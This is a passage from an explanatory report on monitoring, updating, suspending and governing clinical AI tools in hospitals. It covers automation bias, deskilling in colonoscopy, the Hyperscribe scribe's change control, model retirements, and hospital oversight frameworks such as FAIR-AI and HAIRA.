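A hospital therefore can't treat a lack of reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, as a sign that a tool is safe, especially if the tool is a scribe or chatbot that the law may not treat as a device. The hospital needs to collect its own reports, with the details that MAUDE often lacks: the date and place, the software version, what the tool displayed, what the clinician did next and what happened to the patient. A short form that accepts near misses would collect far more reports than one reserved for injuries.

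### Over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor may make a mistake because they followed the tool's suggestion, or fail to act because the tool raised no alarm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review that links the bias to heavy workload, inexperience and systems whose reasoning users can't see.

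Reliance on an AI tool is hard to observe in ordinary care because nobody knows what the doctor would have decided alone. Rohren and colleagues recorded one probable case with the haemorrhage detector. Experiments can measure reliance better because researchers control when the tool is wrong.

In a 2023 randomized study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

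| Help from AI | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The harm from the bad model was about four times the benefit from the good one. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model barely helped, and the small improvement could have been chance. This casts serious doubt on the idea that doctors can catch a tool's errors if it shows its reasoning.

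The study probably overstates the danger for a typical product. It was an online survey with no real patients, the clinicians had no experience with the model, and a vendor is unlikely to sell one with such a crude bias. But a real model can develop a similar fault after launch, and clinicians who have trusted it for a year might be even slower to notice.

### Ignored alerts

The opposite failure is to dismiss good advice, as the officers in the Kenyan trial often did. A clinic can count overrides automatically, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how many alerts are wrong. In the local test of the kidney warnings, only 15.5% of warnings were correct at the clinic's rate of risky orders. A clinician who judged every warning correctly would dismiss about 85% of them.

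An override rate of 99% would then mean that clinicians were ignoring nearly all the true warnings as well as the false ones. A rate of 50% would mean that they were changing many safe orders, even though it might look like better cooperation. To tell good decisions from bad ones, the clinic could have a doctor review 20 dismissed warnings and 20 accepted ones each month. It should also review some visits without a warning, because an override count doesn't include problems the tool missed.

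If clinicians dismiss most warnings because most are false, telling them to pay more attention won't help for long. The clinic would do better to raise the alert threshold or remove the least useful warnings, even though some risky orders would then trigger no warning.

### Loss of skill

Switching a tool off can also affect care if clinicians have come to depend on it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

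Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the introduction:

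| Examinations without AI | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After it arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain it. They may have begun to wait for the software to point things out and searched less carefully without it.

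There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The study was observational, and different patients came in the two periods. The centres also became much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, the detection rate was only about 25%, lower than before the software arrived. Losing skill at working alone wouldn't by itself explain that, so something else had probably changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

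The result is best treated as a warning until a better study tests it. Researchers could randomly assign centres to get the software earlier or later, then compare doctors' unaided work in the two groups over the same months. Meanwhile, a hospital can schedule some days without the tool, as the Polish centres did. It could use those days to check whether unaided performance was falling, and staff would get practice working without the software in case it fails.

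### Clinicians' part in monitoring

Clinicians notice problems that no dashboard records, but they may have little formal part in monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news article, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal.

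The finding is plausible, but the article's headline greatly overstates the evidence. Researchers studying a model's accuracy might not mention a monthly safety meeting even if the hospital held one. Some places also do have oversight after launch. In Thomas and colleagues' study, for example, consultants rechecked skin lesions. The safer conclusion is that few researchers describe such oversight, which makes it hard for other hospitals to copy.

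Interviews suggest that the problem goes beyond poor reporting. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians described limited legal and organizational support for dealing with a tool's errors. They also wanted to know how to act on its output, while the experts were more concerned with performance figures. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but a monthly report of AUC values would not have given these clinicians what they wanted.

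*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in England's National Health Service. At launch, data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, but staff training, local validation, and plans for monitoring and stopping the systems were less so. The scores are only a rough guide because the researchers didn't test whether different assessors would agree.

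Having a doctor check each output doesn't fill this gap by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) argues that such oversight is meaningful only if the doctor knows how the tool tends to fail, can see the underlying clinical information, has the time and authority to reject the advice, and can work safely without the tool. Even a doctor who meets all these conditions sees one patient at a time, so a small rise in errors is hard to notice. In the scribe example, a rise from 2% to 3% would give a doctor with 24 visits a week about one more bad note a month.

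## Controlling updates, suspension and retirement

Monitoring can reveal that an AI scribe is making more errors, but someone then has to change the tool or switch it off. Even when nothing is wrong, vendors rewrite the model's instructions, add features or replace the model. An update that helps most patients can still make the tool worse for a few.

### A routine for updates

The clinic first has to know which version it is using. A tool's behaviour depends on the model and its release date, the vendor's instructions (the prompt), the settings, and any source the tool consults, such as a list of drug interactions. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI that gives dietary advice, recommends recording all of these. When a vendor doesn't disclose all of these details, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* suggests recording the vendor's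 name for the version, the exact dates of use and a saved set of typical outputs.

The clinic with the kidney warnings could keep 50 test charts and run them through the tool every month. If the answers change more than they usually do between runs, and the vendor hasn't announced an update, someone should call the vendor.

The clinic then sorts changes by how much harm they could do, for example like this:

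| Change | Example | Test before release | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | New colour for the warning box | Check that it displays properly | Everyone at once |
| Setting or data source | Lower alert threshold | The tests it could affect | Two clinicians, then everyone |
| Prompt or model | New language model | All test charts and a short silent trial | Two clinicians, then four, then everyone |
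| New use | Warnings for children | Full local testing | As for a new product |

Published advice differs on how much to retest after an update. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* accepts partial retesting only if the change is isolated and can't alter clinical decisions. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that developers repeat every test they ran before the first release whenever they refine a model. This stricter rule is safer when the tests are automatic and quick. But a clinic that had to repeat a nine-week silent trial for every small edit would probably stop accepting edits, including those that fix errors.

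The most useful test runs the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the clinic has 200 past orders that it knows were risky. The old version flags 180 of them and the new version flags 188. The gain of 8 could be due to chance. The new version may also have caught 14 orders that the old one missed, while missing 6 that the old one caught. A doctor should read those 6, because they might all involve the same drug.

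*Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* recommends deciding in advance which measures and patient groups to recheck, and how much worse a result may get before the update fails. These checks matter even when the new model is expected to be better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models generally scored higher on average, but it advises against treating a recent release date as a sign of quality because models from the same period varied so much.

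Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. If two of the eight clinicians use the new version for two weeks, they will have about 96 visits. A fault that affects one visit in 20 will almost certainly appear, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 9% chance of appearing. The clinic therefore needs to be able to return to the old version for some time after everyone has switched.

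Freezing a version prevents unexpected changes from the vendor, but the clinic still has to retest it from time to time. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* points out that local changes, such as a new laboratory analyser, can also make earlier test results invalid. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months while their models and alert thresholds stayed the same, and attributes the changes it observed to the conditions in which the systems operated.

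### Hyperscribe's four stages

Few developers have published a detailed account of such a routine for a product in live use. Shah and colleagues did so for Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's ambient scribe, which processes short stretches of audio during the visit and turns them into chart entries in four stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What it knows about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audio to transcript | Writes down the conversation and labels the speakers | Only the audio |
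| 2. Transcript to instructions | Picks out what belongs in the chart, such as a relative's illness | The labelled transcript |
| 3. Instructions to parameters | Fills in the fields of each entry, with standard codes for diagnoses and drugs | Basic details such as age and sex |
| 4. Parameters to commands | Creates the chart entry, choosing from a fixed list of actions | The full chart |

The model receives the full chart only at the end so that it is less likely to record an old diagnosis that nobody mentioned at this visit. It can revise earlier entries using later audio, which helps when a patient mentions something important just before leaving.

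When audit logging is on, Hyperscribe saves the prompt and response at every stage. Suppose a patient says that her father has bipolar disorder, and the chart then lists the disorder as hers. An engineer can read the saved outputs in sequence to find where the error arose, though they don't show why the model made it. If the transcript is correct but the instruction already lists the disorder as hers, the error arose in stage 2. With a scribe that goes from transcript to finished note in one step, the engineer would have only the transcript and the wrong note.

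### One fault, from complaint to fix

Between September and December 2025, clinicians sent Canvas Medical 107 comments during or after real visits. Eight were complaints of this kind, about words credited to the wrong person. One came from the clinician whose patient had described her father's psychiatric problems.

The team traced the fault to the stage 2 prompt, which gave vague directions for recognizing speakers. It rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to a speech-to-text service better at telling speakers apart. After these changes, only two more such complaints arrived.

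This is a good example of a complaint leading to a specific repair, but it is weak evidence that the repair worked. A fall from six complaints to two could be chance, especially since Shah and colleagues don't report the number of visits before and after. The team also made two changes at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. In the father's case, the patient herself was speaking, so labelling the speaker correctly would not be enough. The software also has to work out whom she is talking about.

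Shah and colleagues say their staged design lets them change one prompt "without needing to re-validate or re-engineer other pipeline stages". That overstates the benefit, because stages 3 and 4 use stage 2's output. A prompt that is too strict about relatives might drop the family history, and the omission would appear only in the finished note. It is safer to follow their general rule that every change must pass all the test cases before release.

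But the test cases couldn't check the whole repair. Each of the 823 cases starts from a transcript with the speakers already labeled, so it bypasses the speech-to-text service. A few dozen recordings by actors, with a known speaker for every line, would test that part too.

### Seven versions on 823 cases

Each version of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models. An LLM judge scored the notes against the clinicians' rubrics. A quarter of the notes scored below the figure in the last column.

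| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Stricter format for the details of chart entries | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detecting instructions one note section at a time | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple stages | 94.8% | 81.0% |
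| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median barely changed for four versions, then rose sharply when the team updated the underlying models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than prompts or formats did. Most of the 11-point gain therefore probably came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models, and a competitor that installed them might have gained about as much.

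The tests were still useful for change control. They gave the team a reason to accept the new models and suggested that smaller models could handle the simple stages. Using smaller models there cut running costs by an estimated 20–30% with no visible loss of quality.

Shah and colleagues don't say how large a drop would have blocked a release. The lower quartile fell by about four points between versions 1 and 3, which some teams would treat as a failure. The median is also a poor guide to the worst notes. Version 5's scores had a median of 95% but a standard deviation of 28 points, which is roughly the spread that would result if one note in ten scored zero and the rest scored about 92%. A release rule for a medical product should include a limit on the share of very bad notes.

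The median also pools notes from two suppliers' models, although clinicians preferred the Anthropic notes. A clinic's own copy may differ from every version in the table, because customers can modify the software and connect it to any language model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EMR company Canvas Medical launches Hyperscribe, an open source AI copilot*. A customer who does this has a new version and needs to test it.

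### Comments from live use

In September 2025, 79% of the comments reported errors and 14% were positive. By December, 30% reported errors and 45% were positive. Shah and colleagues describe this change as evidence that their governance drives improvement users can see.

The monthly numbers may be very small, since the percentages (78.6% and 14.3%, then 30.0% and 45.0%) would fit 11 error reports among 14 comments in September and 6 among 20 in December. A difference that large would still be unlikely to arise by chance if the comments were independent, but they probably weren't, because one frustrated doctor can write several.

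There was also no control group, so several other explanations remain possible. Clinicians may have learned to use the software better, and Canvas Medical answered some complaints by explaining how it worked. Those with the worst problems may have stopped using it. The language model probably changed too. Shah and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models in the live product, and that model's full name includes the date September 29, 2025. Any clinician whose software ran on it must have been using a different model for nearly all of September, when the complaints were at their worst.

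The version tests make this explanation more plausible. The team credits changes to instruction detection and data formats with ending complaints about thin treatment plans after a November release. (The paper dates the release to 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, but the comments all come from 2025.) Those changes seem to match versions 3 and 4, which scored no better than the baseline. Perhaps the rubrics did not detect thin plans well, as some of their authors suspected. Otherwise, the new models may explain much of the improvement.

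Shah and colleagues reply to some of these doubts. They acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may overrepresent enthusiasts, but argue that the study tests whether complaints lead to repairs, which doesn't require a complete list of faults. They also note that clinicians kept commenting and began to request new features, which suggests they hadn't lost interest.

That fairly answers the worry that users had simply stopped commenting, but it doesn't establish how much the repairs improved the notes. The comments raised problems in four areas 90 times, while the paper's table lists only 19 outcomes of investigations, six of which were software improvements. This isn't a success rate, because one repair can settle many complaints, but readers can't tell what happened to most of them.

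A vendor could get better evidence by giving an update to randomly chosen clinicians first. The scribe company Abridge describes doing this in *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026), an account of its own methods. Updates pass an LLM judge, clinicians' review and outside auditors before going to randomized groups of clinicians, and the company compares ratings and the amount of editing. Abridge doesn't publish enough results for outsiders to check, but Canvas Medical could have used this design to find out whether its repairs worked.

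### Speed, reliability and cost

Hyperscribe took a median of 8.1 seconds to process a segment of audio. The slowest step was detecting instructions, which took a median of 5.9 seconds and more than 16.3 seconds in one case out of 20. Updating to a more capable model may slow the system further, so the team kept reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, out of the live product.

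The 99.6% completion rate comes from the version tests, not from live visits. At least one error occurred in 6.6% of attempts to write a note, usually because the model's output was in the wrong format. Automatic retries recovered 94.2% of these, which left about 0.4% of all attempts incomplete. At that rate, the example clinic would have about 40 visits a year without a finished note. A completed note can still be wrong. A retry can fix a missing bracket, but a well-formatted entry that gives the patient her father's illness wouldn't trigger a retry.

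Computing cost $25,334 for the whole project:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing about 57,000 test notes | $15,000 |
| Scoring them | $10,000 |
| Preparing the cases | $320 |
| LLM-written rubrics | $14 |

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics. At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume, that time cost $91,900, nearly four-fifths of the total of about $117,000. The total understates the cost of governing a tool this way because it leaves out the engineers who investigated complaints and wrote the repairs.

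### What the study leaves out

Canvas Medical funded the work, and the five authors from outside the company helped to evaluate the notes. No outside group reviewed the results or repeated the tests. Other researchers could do so, because Canvas Medical has made the source code public and Shah and colleagues cite a public dataset of the cases. The companion paper calls for independent validation in other record systems.

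The study also has no data on patients' health. Even when a tool's developers describe it as documentation only, it would be reasonable to measure how often the prescriptions it prepares contain the wrong drug or dose.

The paper also leaves out equity, giving no separate scores for any patient group, although it reports that about 65% of the test patients were female and that their median age was 60. A new speech-to-text service could work better for most patients but worse for those with a strong accent, and the medians and 107 comments would probably not reveal this.

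Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one product in one record system, but argue that other developers could build the same loop with different software. That seems right for the basic steps of collecting complaints, tracing faults and retesting. A hospital that buys a closed product and can't read the logs would find the loop harder to build.

### When a supplier withdraws the model

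Of the two language models that Shah and colleagues name, one has been retired and the other is scheduled to shut down. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, so requests to it now fail. OpenAI gave notice for GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026 and will shut it down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI says it gives at least six months for generally available models unless there are safety or compliance concerns.

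Replacing a model can take more than changing its name in the code. Newer Claude models reject the temperature setting, which controls how much the output varies, and a program that still sends it can get an error instead of an answer. Canvas Medical's *Changelog* shows that the company prepared for this on November 19, eleven days before Sonnet 4.5 became unavailable, by making the setting optional in its tools for connecting to Anthropic's models. The November entries don't mention Hyperscribe, so they don't show which model it moved to or how the new version scored.

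The supplier's suggested replacement also needs testing. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, but in the InclusionMed benchmarks Luna ranked much lower for carrying out actions than for reasoning, and much of Hyperscribe's work is carrying out actions. Luna may still be better than GPT-4.1. Running it through the 823 cases would cost about $3,600 and could reveal problems before they appear in patients' charts.

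Google has withdrawn MedLM, which Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview* describes as a family of models adapted for healthcare. Tech Observer reported that the hospital company HCA Healthcare was using it for documentation in emergency departments and that the scribe company Augmedix had built it into its product. In October 2024, Google Cloud (2024) announced the general release of a tool for searching patients' records that also used MedLM. Access ended less than a year later, on September 29, 2025, according to a reply to arthurbrenno in *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, a thread on Google's customer forum. These sources don't cover how the hospitals and vendors managed the switch, which other hospitals could learn from.

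Developers in general manage the switch away from retired models badly. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined changes to public software projects that had relied on retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Only 40% of the late switches were clearly emergency repairs, so not all the late projects had broken. Many of the projects may have been hobbies, and a medical vendor should do better, but popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones.

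About 8% of the switches followed a silent failure, which is the most worrying finding for medicine. In one project, an app for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the kidney software failed silently, it would show no warnings, and clinicians would take that to mean their orders were safe. The clinic can guard against this by entering a risky order for a fictional patient each morning and checking that the warning appears.

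Clinics may not hear in time that a model is being withdrawn. Anthropic emails the customers who use the model directly, usually the vendor rather than the clinic. The withdrawal date can also depend on which company's servers run the model. A reply to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum said GPT-4o would stop working on Microsoft's cloud on March 31, 2026, while OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. Clinics should ask their vendor which date applies.

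A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that releases of Claude 3.5 with the same name but different dates had different medical scores. Vendors may not announce changes to the finished product either. Abridge writes that it ships updates "quietly", without asking health systems to install new versions. This saves hospitals work, and the company's testing may be better than most hospitals could manage. But a hospital that doesn't know about an update can easily misread its monitoring data, for example when doctors suddenly edit their drafts less. A dated notice would solve this without interrupting anyone.

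Running an open model on the hospital's own computers avoids forced withdrawals, because the hospital keeps a copy. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests this as one safeguard. Running a model locally requires hardware and staff that a clinic with eight clinicians doesn't have, so the realistic protection for most small clinics is a vendor that starts testing a replacement early.

### Suspending a tool and going back

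A vendor can return to the previous version of a model only while that version is still available. After November 30, 2026, no developer could return to Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own service. A vendor with 60 days' notice should therefore finish switching well before the deadline. It could spend three weeks on tests and two on a release to a few clinicians, then move everyone over with three weeks left to go back to the old model if needed.

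Restoring the old software also leaves the new version's mistakes in place. If a faulty update to Hyperscribe had added wrong diagnoses to 30 charts, someone would have to find and correct all 30. This is much easier if every entry lists the software version that created it, which is a practical reason for the record-keeping at the start of the routine.

Sometimes there is no safe version to go back to, and the clinic has to suspend the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping, with a new validation before the tool returns where the change warrants it. For the kidney software, they might look like this:

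| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The morning test order produces no warning | Switch off that day and check kidney results by hand |
| One patient's details appear in another's chart | Switch off at once and search the logs for more cases |
| False warnings double for two weeks | Return to the previous version and investigate |
| The supplier sets a retirement date | Test the replacement, and switch off by that date if it fails |

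During the suspension, the clinic can test the repair in a silent trial.

The second row is a realistic concern. Shah and colleagues include a table of how the Hyperscribe team classified complaints, which gives "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of an issue that needed extended research. They don't say how many patients it affected, whether the team found the cause or whether anyone switched the software off during the search. They describe a rule for releasing new versions but none for stopping the current one. This gap matters more than any weakness in the scores because the tool writes to patients' charts.

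Mix-ups of this kind can come from ordinary software faults rather than the AI. Canvas Medical's November 2026 changelog lists a fix for one that could add a refill decision to another patient's note. A clinic may not know the cause of such an error for days, so it shouldn't wait to find out before deciding whether to suspend the AI.

### Retiring a tool

*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* lists the main tasks for retiring an AI system: moving the data, recording the lessons learned and telling the people affected. If the system acts in the health record, the clinic should also remove the system's access to charts, keep its logs in case a patient later reports harm, and check that no other program depends on its output. If it issues warnings, clinicians need to know the exact day they will stop, and someone should count risky orders before and after that day.

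Very little published evidence shows how hospitals suspend or retire AI tools in practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* collects proposals for both but doesn't describe a hospital that followed them. The imaging team in the study by Cook and colleagues replaced a model, and Ren and colleagues counted manufacturers' recalls, but neither study shows how long a hospital took to stop using a failing tool or what happened to patients in the meantime.

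Suspensions may not be rare, even though few are reported. A hospital that switches off a disappointing tool has little reason to write a paper about it, and its vendor has even less. A one-page report of each suspension would help other hospitals set their own suspension thresholds if it gave the dates of the first warning sign and the shutdown, the number of patients affected, and how staff worked without the tool.

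## Assigning responsibility within a hospital

A hospital can switch off a failing tool the same afternoon only if someone has the authority to do it, and it is often unclear who does. Chang and colleagues found that at three-quarters of hospitals, several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Dividing the work this way may be sensible, since no single department has all the skills, but it can also lead each group to assume another is checking.

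### Who decides, pays, watches and answers

Hospitals often have a committee decide on a tool and give much of the remaining work to a "business owner", the leader responsible for using it. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at Advocate Health, a large American health system. There, the business owner of a clinical tool must be a clinical leader, who supplies the evidence for the tool and then regularly confirms that it still works as intended.

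The owner usually asked for the tool, so they may be reluctant to report that it was a mistake. Having someone from another department check a sample of the tool's output would help.

Whoever pays for the tool also has to pay for checking it. At $100 an hour, the example clinic's weekly review of 50 notes would cost about $20,000 a year, and the reviews will probably stop if nobody budgets for them.

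Responsibility for the tool is harder to assign to one person. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes how North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, divides it. Clinicians are responsible for clinical judgment, operational leaders for business decisions, and the hospital for privacy, safety and patients' trust. The article is sponsored and Batchelder is a paid adviser to hospitals on governance, so the account may be flattering.

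### A wrong dose in a chart

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 15 mg of prednisone a day, and the scribe writes 50 mg. The doctor skims the draft and signs it. A month later a colleague renews the prescription from the note, and the pharmacist calls to ask whether 50 mg is right. A hospital might divide the work like this:

| Who | Before launch | When the error comes to light | Afterwards |
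|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Learns what errors the scribe tends to make | Corrects the chart, calls the patient and reports the error | Checks the dose in every draft |
| IT department | Records the version and limits what the scribe can enter without approval | Saves the logs and can switch the scribe off | Tests the repair on the hospital's own system |
| Vendor | Discloses known errors and agrees to help investigate new ones | Traces the fault and warns other customers | Fixes the fault and announces the new version |
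| Business owner | Sets aside staff time for checking | Has someone search other notes for the same error | Reports the findings to the committee |
| Committee | Sets conditions for use and suspension | Decides whether to suspend the scribe | Decides whether it can return, and tells the board |

In an emergency, the IT department shouldn't have to wait for the committee to meet. The committee can authorize one or two people in advance to suspend the tool, and it can review their decision later.

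The doctor who signs a note shouldn't be the only person responsible for the scribe's errors, because one doctor may see too few of them to notice a pattern. If the scribe gets a dose wrong in one note out of 500, each clinician in the example clinic will have only two or three wrong doses a year. Someone who collects all 20 reports might notice that most involve numbers that sound alike.

The clinic could then change the software as well as tell doctors to be careful. Ko (2026) argues for controls at the point where clinicians use generative AI, including human verification and limits on what the AI can write to the record. In this case, the software might require the doctor to confirm each dose separately before adding it to the medication list.

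### What the committee does at each stage

In early 2025, physicians at North Country asked whether patients had to consent to the use of an AI scribe, since the vendor would store the recordings on its own servers. The hospital's ethics committee recommended asking for consent and creating a separate AI committee, which includes clinicians and people from IT, operations, compliance and ethics. Some members had little or no experience with AI, which Batchelder and Dale consider useful because newcomers ask basic questions about what could go wrong.

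A department that wants to select a tool fills in a form covering the problem, expected benefits, risks, data, cost, human oversight and business owner. The vendor answers questions about testing, bias and maintenance. The committee then makes a written recommendation to approve, conditionally approve or defer the tool. Administrative tools that play no part in patient care decisions can get a faster review.

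The hospital checks training, data security and performance measures before launch. Afterwards the owner reports results to the committee, which reassesses each tool every year and after major upgrades. Batchelder and Dale give no criteria for suspending or retiring a tool. The committee could require that the scribe be suspended after any dose error that reaches a patient and stay suspended until someone has searched for similar cases.

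Some AI never goes through this process because it arrives in an upgrade to software the hospital already has. DHInsights's *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that intake committees now exist almost everywhere, but that AI switched on inside existing software can bypass them. A register helps if it covers every tool, however it arrived. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* describes a registration rule for all algorithms that may affect patient care.

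Hospitals disagree about whether they need an AI committee and who should sit on it. A data scientist and a chief quality officer lead Duke's committee, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) calls for nurses to have seats and protected time, because they enter much of the data and are often the last people who can stop a bad recommendation. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system, has no separate AI committee. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), it wrote responsibility for AI into the charters of its existing board committees, and its review teams aim to decide on each idea within 30 days.

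### FAIR-AI's review steps and risk classes

Wells and colleagues call their framework FAIR-AI. They based it on a literature review, 23 interviews and a workshop with 33 participants. Its purpose is to review harmless tools quickly and spend more time on the others:

1. The business owner describes the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst case and the evidence.
2. A data scientist answers ten screening questions, for example whether the tool could cause more than minor harm, uses sensitive data or would be hard to monitor. A tool is low risk only if none of the ten raises a concern.
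3. For any other tool, the data scientist and the owner work through 16 further questions on matters such as benefit, performance across patient groups and human oversight. One high-risk answer makes the whole tool high risk. Otherwise it is moderate risk, unless the discussion resolves the original concerns.
4. The committee discusses each high-risk tool and can approve it under strict conditions, limit it to a pilot or study, or refuse it.
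5. After approval, the owner regularly confirms that the use, data and workflow haven't substantially changed, that the tool delivers its benefits, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have appeared. High-risk tools also need a plain-language label and repeated training for users.

Wells and colleagues deliberately avoided adding up a risk score, because an average can hide one serious danger.

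An ambient scribe can't pass the screen because it records people. Under the later questions, recording counts as high risk, so every scribe should go to the committee. But the paper also describes moderate-risk tools as those that may influence documentation but whose output people review, which fits most scribes. Two reviewers could easily classify the same scribe differently, and Wells and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may need changes to prevent this. The prednisone case is a good reason to choose the stricter class.

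The screen rated about half of the tools reviewed at Advocate Health as low risk, so it probably saves a lot of time. To find out whether it sorts tools correctly, the health system would also need to count how many tools rated low risk later caused problems.

### The maturity model

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) presents HAIRA, a five-level model for assessing a whole organization, whereas FAIR-AI assesses one tool at a time. HAIRA is based on recommendations from a review of published frameworks (35 according to the abstract, 29 according to the results). It covers seven domains: organizational structure, defining the problem, evaluating outside products, developing algorithms, local validation, deployment, and monitoring. The table shows three of these domains and the staff each level requires.

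| Level | Structure | Local validation | Monitoring | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Existing leaders decide | Basic acceptance tests | Users report problems | Basic IT and vendor support |
| 2. Defined | Basic committee of clinicians and IT staff | Structured tests | Regular reviews | IT department and quality team |
| 3. Established | Broader committee with defined roles | Thorough tests, including for bias | Set measures and thresholds for action | Data science team |
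| 4. Advanced | Executive in charge of AI | Prospective studies | Real-time, with automatic alerts | AI research teams |
| 5. Leading | Centre that influences industry standards | Studies at several centres | Predicts problems | World-class AI research |

The weakest domain determines the overall level, so a hospital with excellent testing but no live monitoring can't get past Level 2. This rule makes sense for safety, since choosing the scribe carefully wouldn't help the patient on prednisone if nobody collected reports of wrong doses.

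The rule works less well for hospitals that only buy AI. Level 3 includes some in-house development, so under a strict reading these hospitals could never reach it, however carefully they checked their purchases. Hussein and colleagues probably don't intend this, because their worked example of Level 3 requires only a governing body with decision rights, local validation that includes patient groups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. These hospitals would do better to use that shorter list.

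### The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit group, in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025). Later that year they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
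- data security
- quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The guidance recommends regular updates to the hospital's board and says hospitals should discuss responsibility for monitoring when they negotiate with vendors. It also recommends sharing reports of errors through an independent organization, without identifying the hospital. If ten hospitals each report one mix-up between 15 and 50, that organization may recognize a recurring fault that each hospital thought was an isolated error.

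Hospitals should treat a scribe that records doses as a clinical tool, because a colleague may prescribe from its note, as in the prednisone case. The guidance suggests checking tools that only help with documentation less often than tools that inform clinical decisions, which is risky for scribes.

In 2026, CHAI released more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification a week later, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification covers an organization's governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and training and transparency, but it doesn't certify products. Hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation can also apply (MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*).

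Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced on July 29 that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The announcement lists the areas assessed but not how many tools the network has rejected or errors it has found. A patient can infer that the network has procedures for checking an AI scribe, but not how often the scribe gets a dose wrong.

### Evidence that the frameworks work

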